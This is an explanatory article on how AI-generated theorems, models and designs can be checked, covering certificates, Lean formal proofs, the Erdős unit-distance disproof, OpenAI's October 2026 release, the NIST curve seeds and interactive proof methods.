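# How to verify AI-generated theorems, economic models and scientific designs that no human can check

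## What does it mean for a result to be beyond human checking?

Verifying an AI-generated theorem, model or design means deciding whether it is right. For most of the history of AI this took little effort, because researchers tested their systems on questions they could already answer. They could grade a school algebra problem, for example, by comparing the system's answer with a reference answer already known to be right. During 2026, AI systems began to answer large numbers of questions that nobody had answered before, and these have no reference answers. Researchers usually rely on expert reading instead, in which a few specialists go through the work and say whether they believe it. This works as long as the specialists can keep up.

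On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a 199-page proof, written by one of its internal models, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The function's zeros govern the spacing of the prime numbers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie. The full Riemann hypothesis, a stronger claim that puts all the zeros in that region on a single line, was still open at the time, so no one could check 7/8 against a known answer. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis followed in November 2026.

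Suppose a ministry asks an AI system how a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage would affect employment. The system returns 40 pages of equations describing how firms hire and how people look for work, and concludes that employment would fall by half a per cent. The country has never made such a change, so it has no recorded result to compare with this prediction. Or suppose a computer manufacturer asks for a small heat exchanger to cool a chip and receives a drawing of branching channels unlike anything on the market. The manufacturer cannot judge from earlier devices how this one will perform.

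### What "correct" means

The zeta theorem is correct if it follows from the axioms of mathematics by the rules of logic, so measurements are irrelevant to it. A proof with no false steps establishes the theorem permanently, but a single false step on page 140 can invalidate the whole argument.

The minimum-wage model has to pass two tests. Its conclusions must follow mathematically from its assumptions, and its assumptions must fit the world well enough for the model's intended use. There is no exact threshold for "well enough". Every model leaves things out, and one that is good enough to rank two policies may be useless for forecasting next year's unemployment. Waiting for the outcome does not fully settle whether the model is good enough, because if the government raises the minimum wage, it will never see what employment would have been without the increase.

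The heat exchanger design is correct if the exchanger works when built in real metal and run with the manufacturer's actual pump and coolant. A proof about the design helps only to the extent that its equations describe that metal and coolant.

Engineers distinguish between verification, which is checking that a result meets its specification (the exact statement of what it is supposed to satisfy), and validation, which is checking that it fits the real world or its purpose. The manufacturer's specification might require the exchanger to carry away 500 watts while the chip stays below 80 degrees. If the specification omits fatigue, a design can meet both requirements and pass verification, but fail validation because it cracks after two months of heating and cooling. For the economic model, verification means checking the derivation, and validation means checking that the model fits the world.

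Verifying a theorem's proof leaves open whether the statement proved is the one mathematicians cared about. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths* (2026) that software can take over part of the checking, but only trained mathematicians can make sure that the theorem proved is the theorem claimed and that it solves the problem posed.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

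Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it, which gives some reason for hope. Someone who factors 8,051 by trying the primes in order will fail with 22 of them before reaching 83, but checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication. For a 600-digit number, the multiplication is still trivial for a computer, while trial division is hopeless. The pair of factors is a certificate, which is extra data delivered with a result that lets a simple procedure confirm it without repeating the search. The check works the same way no matter who found the factors or how.

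The zeta theorem has no certificate as simple as that, because it concerns infinitely many points and no list of examples can settle it. A formal proof can serve instead, written in a language so precise that a program can check every step. Software for writing and checking such proofs is called a proof assistant, and the one that mathematicians and AI systems use most in 2026 is Lean. The zeta theorem has a Lean version. Leech and colleagues report that its statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's library of definitions and theorems, which people have reviewed. A reader who trusts the program can study those nine lines instead of 199 pages.

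Someone who trusts the program also trusts everything else that must be right for its check to show what it seems to show. Together, these things make up the check's trusted base. For the factors of 8,051, the trusted base is little more than ordinary arithmetic. For a formal proof, it includes the part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects steps, the definitions behind the statement, and any result the proof uses without proving. For a computer simulation of the heat exchanger, it includes the equations of heat flow, the figures for the metal, and the code that solves the equations. For the minimum-wage model, it also includes the employment statistics. A good method of checking has a trusted base small enough for people to inspect.

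### Too long, too hard, too many

Expert reading fails in different ways, and the differences matter because they call for different remedies.

Some arguments are too long for a person to check. A competent reader could follow each step, but their attention would give out before the end. An extreme case is the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the AI company Anthropic announced in September 2026. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 13 million lines of Lean, which AI generated in 11 days. A person reading one line a second for eight hours every day would need about fifteen months to read it.

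A proof can also be hard to check because of its difficulty, which page counts do not measure. OpenAI's October release includes a 62-page paper, a normal length in mathematics, on whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if the equation has a solution in fractions. The paper depends on two others from the same release, one about elliptic curves and one about a question called modularity, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October, when Leech and colleagues wrote. A referee would need to know the theory of computation and two demanding parts of number theory well, or recruit others who do. Poor writing makes checking harder still. In a Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a story from Melissa Lee of Monash University about a senior colleague who tried to read the paper solving a favourite problem. The colleague found it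 so unintelligible that, at a journal, "it would have gone straight into the bin". This is one reader's reaction to one paper, but the reader knew the problem well and wanted to follow the solution.

Results can also be beyond human checking because there are too many of them. If a careful reading takes one specialist a month, which is a guess and too low for some papers, the 722 papers of the October release would take 60 years of work. OpenAI estimates that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Other fields face the same problem. Gans estimates having written perhaps 40 papers in almost two years of relying on AI, and mentions a business school professor at the University of Chicago with more than 200 in 2026 alone. Finding out how often such papers are wrong requires tests against data, but journals clearly lack the referees to review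 them all. Similarly, a design system can draw a thousand heat exchangers in the time a workshop takes to build one.

A machine that checks formal proofs does not tire and can check arguments that people find difficult, and its owner can run as many copies as the budget allows. It therefore addresses all of these troubles for theorems, but it can check only the derivation in the wage model and only the calculations for the heat exchanger.

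### The Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians ran into the limits of expert reading well before AI systems wrote proofs. In 1611 Johannes Kepler stated that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74.05 per cent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes their proof as a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code. After about four years, the journal's panel of referees was almost certain that the proof was right but could not certify all the computer calculations. The full proof did not appear until 2006, a delay that *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) attributes to the referees' difficulties in verifying a complex computer proof.

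The panel had run out of ways to establish that the proof was right, though it had not found it wrong. Without those last few points of certainty, a mathematician has a well-supported belief rather than a theorem. Hales wanted to convince the world, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to rewrite the whole argument as a formal proof. It took about 20 work-years, by Hales's own figure, and came to about 500,000 lines. A computer with a 2 GHz processor could then check the main statement in about five hours, although the inequalities it relies on needed a much longer computation of their own.

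So anyone with a computer could now repeat the check that a panel of experts had been unable to complete. The ultimate aim stated in the 2009 paper was a proof inside a single proof assistant, but the finished version combines two, HOL Light and Isabelle. A sceptic still has to trust both programs and the way results pass from one to the other, but these can be examined and are far smaller than the proof.

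The obstacle was the labour required, since a field will spend 20 work-years on a famous theorem that is four centuries old, but on very little else. Hales judges that this changed in 2026, when autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language by an AI system, became practical.

### A counterexample to Erdős

A disproof announced in May 2026 was checked in both ways, first by expert readers and then by formal proof. The problem is how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give *n* − 1 such pairs. A well-chosen square grid gives slightly more, about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) for some constant *c*, where the exponent falls slowly towards 1 as *n* grows. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than the grid. Morrison notes in *Erdős's unit-distance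 conjecture is false* that the conjecture stood for 80 years and that most experts believed it. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved it. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs one unit apart.

The construction starts by reinterpreting the old grid as the complex numbers *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole, which belong to one of the simplest of the number systems called number fields. If a field contains a number of absolute value 1, adding that number to any point gives another point one unit away, so a field with many such numbers yields many unit distances. The model's novel step was to let the degree of the field, roughly its number of independent dimensions, grow without limit. This works only if the numbers of absolute value 1 increase in number fast enough and the points do not spread out too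 thinly. Theorems from the 1960s about infinite towers of number fields provide fields that meet both conditions. Finally, the construction takes the points in a bounded region and projects them onto the plane.

Nobody can check this counterexample by drawing the points and counting. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) works out a version in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. For *n*^ε to reach even 2, *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. The counterexample is known only through an argument, so mathematicians had to check that argument instead.

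OpenAI had given mathematicians early access, and its announcement included their statements that they had checked the proof and believed it. In the Xena post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London writes that he knew many of these people and trusted a few of them. Expert reading normally convinces others through this kind of trust. Alon and colleagues, nine mathematicians in all, went further than vouching for the proof and rebuilt it. The model had used many prime numbers at once, which required delicate control over the tower of fields. Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that a single prime was enough. The group also replaced the model's tower with a simpler kind and judged one part of the original "unnecessarily subtle". People who can shorten and generalise an argument have understood it, and their version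 gives other readers an independent route to the same theorem.

The conditions for expert reading were close to ideal. Nine leading mathematicians took the time to read a single paper on a famous problem, and its argument was compact enough to follow and built from ideas that specialists already knew.

The formal proofs followed quickly, and they show how much can go unnoticed in a trusted base. On 28 May the company Logical Intelligence announced in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) that it had formally verified the result. Buzzard had looked at the code with a colleague, and the account on Xena says the company had proved only that a profound theorem of number theory implies the counterexample. The theorem itself, whose proof takes more than 100 pages, remained an assumption. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a second formal proof, which rests on the same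 two results from the earlier literature and has 14,831 lines, compared with roughly 33,000 for Logical Intelligence's. Its developers checked their formal wording of those two results against the published sources by hand. Mathematicians have relied on both results for decades, so the assumption was a mild one, but a reader still had to trust it.

On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version of the formal proof that assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. An OpenAI model wrote its 1.2 million lines in three weeks. Xena compares it with Mathlib, which took nine years to reach 2.3 million lines. Removing the last assumptions made the formal proof about 36 times as long as Logical Intelligence's, and far too long for anyone to read.

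Nobody has to read a formal proof if the theorem is stated correctly. Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, a package for auditing another formal disproof of the unit distance conjecture, identifies a single file for the auditor to read. That file defines the count of unit distances, states the theorem, and depends only on Mathlib. If the definition and statement express what was intended, a successful run of the checking program certifies the theorem, and the auditor doesn't need to read the proof code.

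Some mathematicians have already changed how they release results. According to Computational Complexity, Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the equations of fluid flow, made three results public in September 2026 and held back a fourth because its Lean verification had not finished.

### The release of October 2026

The zeta theorem was part of a much larger release. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, says a human author of one proof would have won "an instant Fields Medal". The article also reports alarm about how so many papers would affect peer review.

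Accounts of the release give different totals because they count different things. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 families, one for each problem. "More than 350" findings, in The Straits Times, and "nearly 400", in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), are roundings of 372. A total of 719 manuscripts excludes three that OpenAI soon withdrew. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. These claimed full solutions cover about 6 per cent of the problems that the model tried.

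OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions formal versions of "many" proofs, written in Lean, and promises more. Signal Desk, relaying a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's own number as 300 main results against 719 manuscripts, or 42 per cent. Leech and colleagues repeat the 42 per cent and describe it as complete certificates of correctness, which is too generous. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post of 12 November, Buzzard puts the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45 per cent and counts 290 theorems that have it. For about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that dates from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from partway through the text. Excluding the 38 leaves about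 250 theorems. If each of the 290 belongs to a different paper, about four papers in ten came with Lean code, and about one in three with Lean code for its main result.

On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated the argument of one paper and a construction that the other two had taken from it. An error in an unchecked paper can invalidate others that build on it, and the 62-page paper on equations in fractions also relies on other papers in the release. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level. The 17 affected papers are 2.4 per cent of the release, but this is only a minimum estimate of the error rate, since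 hardly anyone could have read much of the release in four days.

None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean version, according to Xena. A proof assistant would reject a step with the wrong sign, but the withdrawals are only weak evidence that the formal versions are safe. A single error led to all three withdrawals, so they count as one observation, and more than half of the release had no Lean code, so the error could easily have fallen in that part by chance. OpenAI has said that some of the results without a formal version could have issues, and that it will fix them quickly.

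Some of the papers do have Lean code, but in the autumn of 2026 it was unclear whether the formal statements in that code matched the theorems in the text. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed this. A month later, Buzzard found that nobody had yet run the necessary tests for many of the papers, though he saw no reason to expect any of them to fail.

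## Which results can be checked without following how they were found?

In 2026, AI systems produced a few research results that are about as easy to check as the factors of 8,051. One of them settled an old question in cryptography.

### The curve seeds

Much of the web relies on a digital signature standard called ECDSA, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2000. The standard lists elliptic curves, each with a 20-byte string called a "seed". A fixed public scrambling procedure, known as a hash, turns the seed into one of the numbers that define the curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried seed after seed until it reached a curve it could break. The usual, more innocent story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a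 joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgotten the wording.

In October 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude found that the seeds came instead from drand48, an ordinary random number generator on Unix systems, started from the time on the computer's clock. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes starting the generator with a timestamp, drawing one byte at a time, treating each run of 20 bytes as a candidate seed, and rejecting it if the resulting curve is not valid. For the widely used curve P-256, the timestamp is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed is candidate number 1,842.

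Those two numbers are a certificate. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote a separate version of the generator and recovered the published seeds. Coincidence is not a serious possibility, because two years contain about 63 million seconds, and even 10,000 candidates for each second would make only 6 × 10¹¹ strings, while 20 bytes can take about 10⁴⁸ values. A sceptic can repeat the check without trusting Anthropic or knowing why Claude tried the clock.

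The recomputation does not explain why the NSA skipped some valid seeds. The recipe yields roughly twice as many as the standards contain. At the P-256 timestamp, for instance, candidate 876 also passes every known test, but the NSA did not use it. Valsorda considered several explanations, including a bug, but none fit well.

Because of this gap, Valsorda needed a separate argument to rule out a planted weakness, based on how much choice the NSA had. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to aim for a hypothetical class of weak curves with 70 bits of freedom, meaning 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from. The NSA would have had barely 30 bits if it could choose any second in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. That is too few for the Bernstein–Lange technique, even if the agency picked the timestamp on purpose.

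### Multiplying matrices with fewer steps

A certificate can also cover infinitely many cases if algebra deals with them all at once. The standard way to multiply two 3×3 matrices *A* and *B* takes 27 multiplications, because each of the nine entries of the result is a sum of three products, such as *c*₂₂ = *a*₂₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₂₂*b*₂₂ + *a*₂₃*b*₃₂. In 1976 Julian Laderman found a scheme with 23 multiplications. It adds and subtracts entries within each matrix, multiplies 23 pairs of the resulting sums, and combines the products. Nobody has got below 23, but researchers have kept reducing the number of additions.

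In *55 Additions Suffice for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication at Rank 23*, Karunaratne and Idamekorala (2026) used AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to lower the record for the fewest additions needed to multiply 3x3 matrices with 23 products from 56 to 55. The agents found a shorter sequence of additions for the 23 products in a scheme that Andrew Perminov had already published.

A reader can test any entry by expanding it. The scheme computes *c*₂₂ from three products that are exactly the schoolbook terms. The entry *c*₃₃ is less obvious. Writing *s* for *a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂ − *a*₁₃, the scheme computes it as

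(*s* + *a*₃₂ − *a*₃₃)*b*₂₃ − *a*₃₃*b*₃₁ − *a*₃₃*b*₃₂ + *s*(*b*₃₁ + *b*₃₂ + *b*₃₃) + *a*₃₁*b*₁₃ − (*s* − *a*₃₃)(*b*₂₃ + *b*₃₁ + *b*₃₂ + *b*₃₃).

All the terms containing *s* cancel, and *a*₃₃*b*₃₃ is the only term containing *a*₃₃ that remains. That leaves *a*₃₁*b*₁₃ + *a*₃₂*b*₂₃ + *a*₃₃*b*₃₃, which is the correct entry. The full check does this for all nine entries. Each could contain any of the 81 products of an *a* with a *b*, so there are 729 coefficients, of which 27 must equal 1 and the rest 0. Independent programs in two languages confirmed all 729. They used exact whole numbers and symbols rather than sample matrices, so the result holds for every pair of 3×3 matrices.

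The specification has to include the kind of arithmetic the scheme is for. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a scheme, found by the AI system AlphaTensor, that multiplies 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so expanding it over the ordinary integers would produce errors. A later AI-found scheme needs 48 multiplications but works over the complex numbers, and *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) converts it into one that uses only rational coefficients.

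Karunaratne and Idamekorala also prove that no way of arranging the additions for Perminov's particular products uses fewer than 55. Expanding the algebra cannot confirm that no shorter arrangement exists. Their program searched exhaustively for one, so a sceptic has to examine the search as well as its output. They leave open whether a different set of 23 products would need fewer additions. The project had originally looked for a scheme with 22 products, and its failure to find one is little evidence that none exists.

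### Freivalds' check

Sometimes a system gives a user only an answer, such as a matrix *C* that is supposed to be the product of two given 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, *A* and *B*. The user could check *C* by multiplying *A* by *B* again, which takes a trillion (10,000³) multiplications by the schoolbook method. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check that needs far fewer multiplications.

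To check whether *C* = *AB*, the checker picks a vector *r*, setting each entry to 0 or 1 by a coin toss. It computes *Br*, then *A*(*Br*), and separately *Cr*. If *C* = *AB*, then *A*(*Br*) always equals *Cr*, so a difference proves that *C* is wrong.

A wrong *C* passes a round with probability at most 1/2. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has some non-zero entry *d*, in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is *d* times *r*ⱼ, plus a quantity that does not depend on *r*ⱼ. Whatever that quantity is, at most one of the two possible values of *r*ⱼ makes the total zero, so the coin flip that sets *r*ⱼ gives a non-zero total at least half the time.

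A small example shows that the bound can be exact. The product of the matrices with rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), (7, 8) has rows (19, 22), (43, 50). Suppose the claimed product *C* has 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), the checker gets (22, 50) from the original matrices and (22, 51) from *C*, and catches the error. With *r* = (1, 0), it gets (19, 43) from both. The checker misses the error exactly when the second coin gives 0, which has probability 1/2.

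A wrong *C* passes twenty independent rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. Each round computes three matrix-vector products, and each product takes 100 million multiplications, so the whole check takes about 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion. The bound holds for every wrong *C*, even one that an adversary designed to look right, as long as the adversary had to deliver *C* before the coin tosses. The arithmetic has to be exact, since rounding can make a correct answer look slightly wrong.

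Freivalds' check needs no extra data from the system that produced *C*, and it is useful because it takes little computation. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) requires, in its definition of a certificate, that the checker do less work than any known method of computing the answer.

### Asking the prover questions

For many problems, nobody knows a check that needs only the answer. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checking, which gets more information by running the same program on other inputs. For example, a program might decide whether two networks, *G* and *H*, are the same apart from the labels on their points. A relabelling that turns one into the other certifies that they are the same, but there is no obvious certificate that they differ.

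To check a program's claim that two networks, *G* and *H*, differ, the checker tosses a coin to pick one of them, relabels it at random, and asks the program whether the result matches *G*. If the networks differ, a correct program always gives the answer that fits the coin toss. If they are the same, the relabelled copy doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the program's answer fits only half the time. The probability that a wrong "they differ" passes 20 rounds is below one in a million. The program only has to answer more questions of the same kind. The check covers one answer on one input, so the program may still be wrong about other networks.

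Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a verifier checks a claim by asking a prover random questions. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may adapt its answers to deceive the verifier. The verifier must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim (completeness), and no prover can convince it of a false claim except with small probability (soundness). *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary certificate, which is like a proof in a book because the reader cannot ask questions.

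Counting solutions shows what the questions achieve. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, each of a form such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", and a solution is a setting of the variables that meets them all. Suppose a prover claims that a formula with 100 variables and 400 conditions has exactly *N* solutions. The verifier cannot try all 2¹⁰⁰ settings. Around 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check such a claim, now known as the sumcheck protocol:

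1. The verifier rewrites the formula as a polynomial that equals 1 at each solution and 0 at every other setting of 0s and 1s. The sum of the polynomial over all settings is then the number of solutions.
2. The prover adds up the polynomial over 99 of the variables and leaves the first one, *x*, open. It sends the result, a polynomial in *x* alone.
3. The verifier checks that the values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to *N*. It then picks a random number *r* and asks the prover to justify the value at *x* = *r* in the same way, with the second variable open.
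4. After 100 rounds every variable has a number in its place, and the verifier computes the polynomial's value directly from the formula.

A prover that claims a false *N* has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree at most 400 agree at no more than 400 points, so the false polynomial almost certainly gives a false value at the random *r*, which the prover must then defend. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, a false count passes all the rounds with probability below one in 10²⁵.

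The *State of the Art Report* (2023) on verified computation recounts how Adi Shamir extended this method in 1992 to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A winning strategy may have far too many branches to write down, but a prover can still convince a fast verifier of who wins. The theorem does not reduce the prover's own work, which may take exponential time.

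Probabilistically checkable proofs require no back-and-forth between prover and checker. The prover writes out one long text in a special redundant format, and the checker reads a few bits of it at random places. By the PCP theorem, from the 1990s, this works for every claim that has an ordinary certificate of polynomial length, and the number of bits the checker reads can stay fixed however long the text is. The format spreads any error so widely that, if the claim is false, at least half of the possible spot checks fail, whatever the prover writes. The prover must commit to the whole text before the checker picks the places.

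The theorem's own proof can't be checked that easily. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding the original proof, and he calls Irit Dinur's later proof the most famous case of a better version being found.

These methods are most useful when the computation is too large to repeat. *Sable* (2026) applies sumcheck to language models. The verifier can confirm that a model with particular weights produced a given text exactly as stated, and a proof made for other weights fails the check. The text may still be false, since the specification covers only the calculation that produced it.

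### Models that prove their own answers

A user can't be sure from a model's average accuracy that a particular answer is right. A model that scores 90 per cent on algebra tests may still get this question wrong. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model to act as the prover in an interactive proof. The model gives an answer, then responds to questions from a verifier that people have written by hand and proved sound.

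Soundness applies to every question and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power and complete information about how the verifier works. The model's success rate, however, is only an average over questions. If the verifier accepts the model's answers to 95 per cent of questions, and wrongly accepts with probability at most one in a million, then at least 94.9999 per cent of the model's answers are correct. On the remaining questions the user usually sees a rejection and can ask again or try another model.

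Amit and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that computes greatest common divisors. This task has simple certificates. For example, the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 can be used to show that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor must then divide 18, so none can be larger.

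"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" gives two methods for training a model to prove its answers to a verifier. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model interacts with the verifier and is rewarded when the verifier accepts. The second idea has spread widely, under the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, into areas from medical reasoning to robotics. But much of that training rewards the model for matching a reference answer, which gives users no way to check a new answer.

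The work appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. Its main restriction remains that someone has to write the verifier by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) still describes self-proving models as relying on a fixed verifier that people specify. The most general verifier available is the checker in a proof assistant, and Amit and colleagues count models that write Lean proofs as self-proving models.

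Other researchers train the verifier too. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) points out that a model that gives sound, checkable proofs on some problems may still fail on others. Its method therefore takes the answer from a separate solver and trains the prover only to write a checkable proof of that answer. A learned verifier can cover questions for which nobody has written an exact test, but its soundness isn't proved in advance and has to be measured against deceptive provers. Debate between AI systems has the same weakness when the judge is a person or a trained model.

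### Claims about all cases

A counterexample is often easy to confirm. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That one multiplication disproves the claim that the formula always gives primes. Testing more cases cannot reliably establish such a claim, because the first counterexample may be very large. George Pólya's 1919 conjecture about prime factors first fails at 906,150,257.

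A computer can settle a claim by checking every case if there are finitely many. *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026) uses AI to find protocols, or rules, by which several computers can agree even if some crash. Its verifier checks every starting state and every pattern of lost messages that the permitted number of crashes could cause. Passing this check proves a protocol correct for that number of computers, but a larger network needs another run or a general argument.

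A claim about an algorithm's growth rate covers inputs of every size. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables, for some fixed *c* above zero. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in its running time as 2 to the power of a constant times *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*). As *n* grows, log log *n*/√(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any positive *c*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

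Running such an algorithm can test its answers. If it produces a solution to a formula, anyone can check it by substituting the values. Both algorithms also count solutions, and sumcheck could in principle confirm a count. But no run could reveal the growth rate of the running time. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the stated bound does nothing cleverer than try every possibility until the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any formula that fits in a computer, the measured running time would therefore grow exponentially and seem to support the hypothesis that the algorithm refutes.

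The growth rate therefore had to be proved. Both companies supplied a proof in Lean, and Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's formal statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali also posted simpler proofs that people can read. None of this makes the algorithm practical, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that it will never beat the search method that working 3-SAT solvers already use.

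Matrix multiplication shows that a finite check can sometimes support a claim about every size. A scheme for multiplying small matrices also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so users can apply it repeatedly to multiply larger ones. The 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices gives an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as *n*^2.79. The finite scheme is the certificate, and a short general argument extends the result to every size. For the growth rate of *n*^(2.25+ε) in OpenAI's October release, the evidence is a proof, which has a Lean version according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). On 24 November OpenAI followed it with a 111-page proof that 9/4 is the exact exponent, which Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes as partly machine-checked. No scheme could certify that 9/4 is exact,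 because that result rules out every possible faster algorithm.

### Fit to the world

A certificate can cover part of the minimum-wage model. If the AI system lists the wages and employment levels that solve the model's equations, the ministry can substitute them and see whether the equations balance. The temperatures that a program calculates inside the heat exchanger can be checked the same way, and some controllers come with certificates that their equations describe a stable system. All of these checks compare numbers with equations. Extra data from the AI system cannot establish whether the equations describe how firms hire, or whether the metal conducts heat as well as its data sheet states.

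The curve seeds had a certificate for a fact about the world, namely what someone at the NSA did in 1997. It worked because the explanation reproduced 20 bytes exactly with little more than a timestamp and a position left adjustable. Economic data rarely narrow the possible explanations that far. A model with a dozen adjustable numbers can fit a short, noisy series of employment figures, and so can a rival model that predicts the opposite effect of a higher minimum wage.

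## How does a computer check a proof that nobody can read?

The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks formal proofs and accepts or rejects them. Lean's kernel checks a proof of 13 million lines the same way as a proof of two lines, so a very small theorem can show how it works.

### Statements as types

Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and text, and many reject a program that divides a name by three. Lean applies the same idea to mathematics. Every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type, meaning an expression that belongs to it. A false statement has no proof because its type has no terms.

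This theorem derives "*q* and *p*" from "*p* and *q*":

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the statement, where *p* and *q* stand for any two statements, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". A proof of an "and" is a pair containing a proof of each half. A proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the left side into a proof of the right side. The second line is such a function. It takes a proof *h* of "*p* and *q*" and returns the second half of *h* followed by the first.

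The kernel checks that the second line fits the first:

1. The statement is an implication and the term is a function. The kernel therefore gives *h* the type *p* ∧ *q* and checks that the function's output has the type *q* ∧ *p*.
2. The output is a pair, so its first member has to prove *q* and its second has to prove *p*.
3. The first member, h.2, is the second half of a proof of *p* ∧ *q*, so it has the type *q*.
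4. The second member, h.1, has the type *p*, so everything fits.

If the pair were in the wrong order, as ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the kernel would reject the proof because h.1 proves *p* where a proof of *q* is required.

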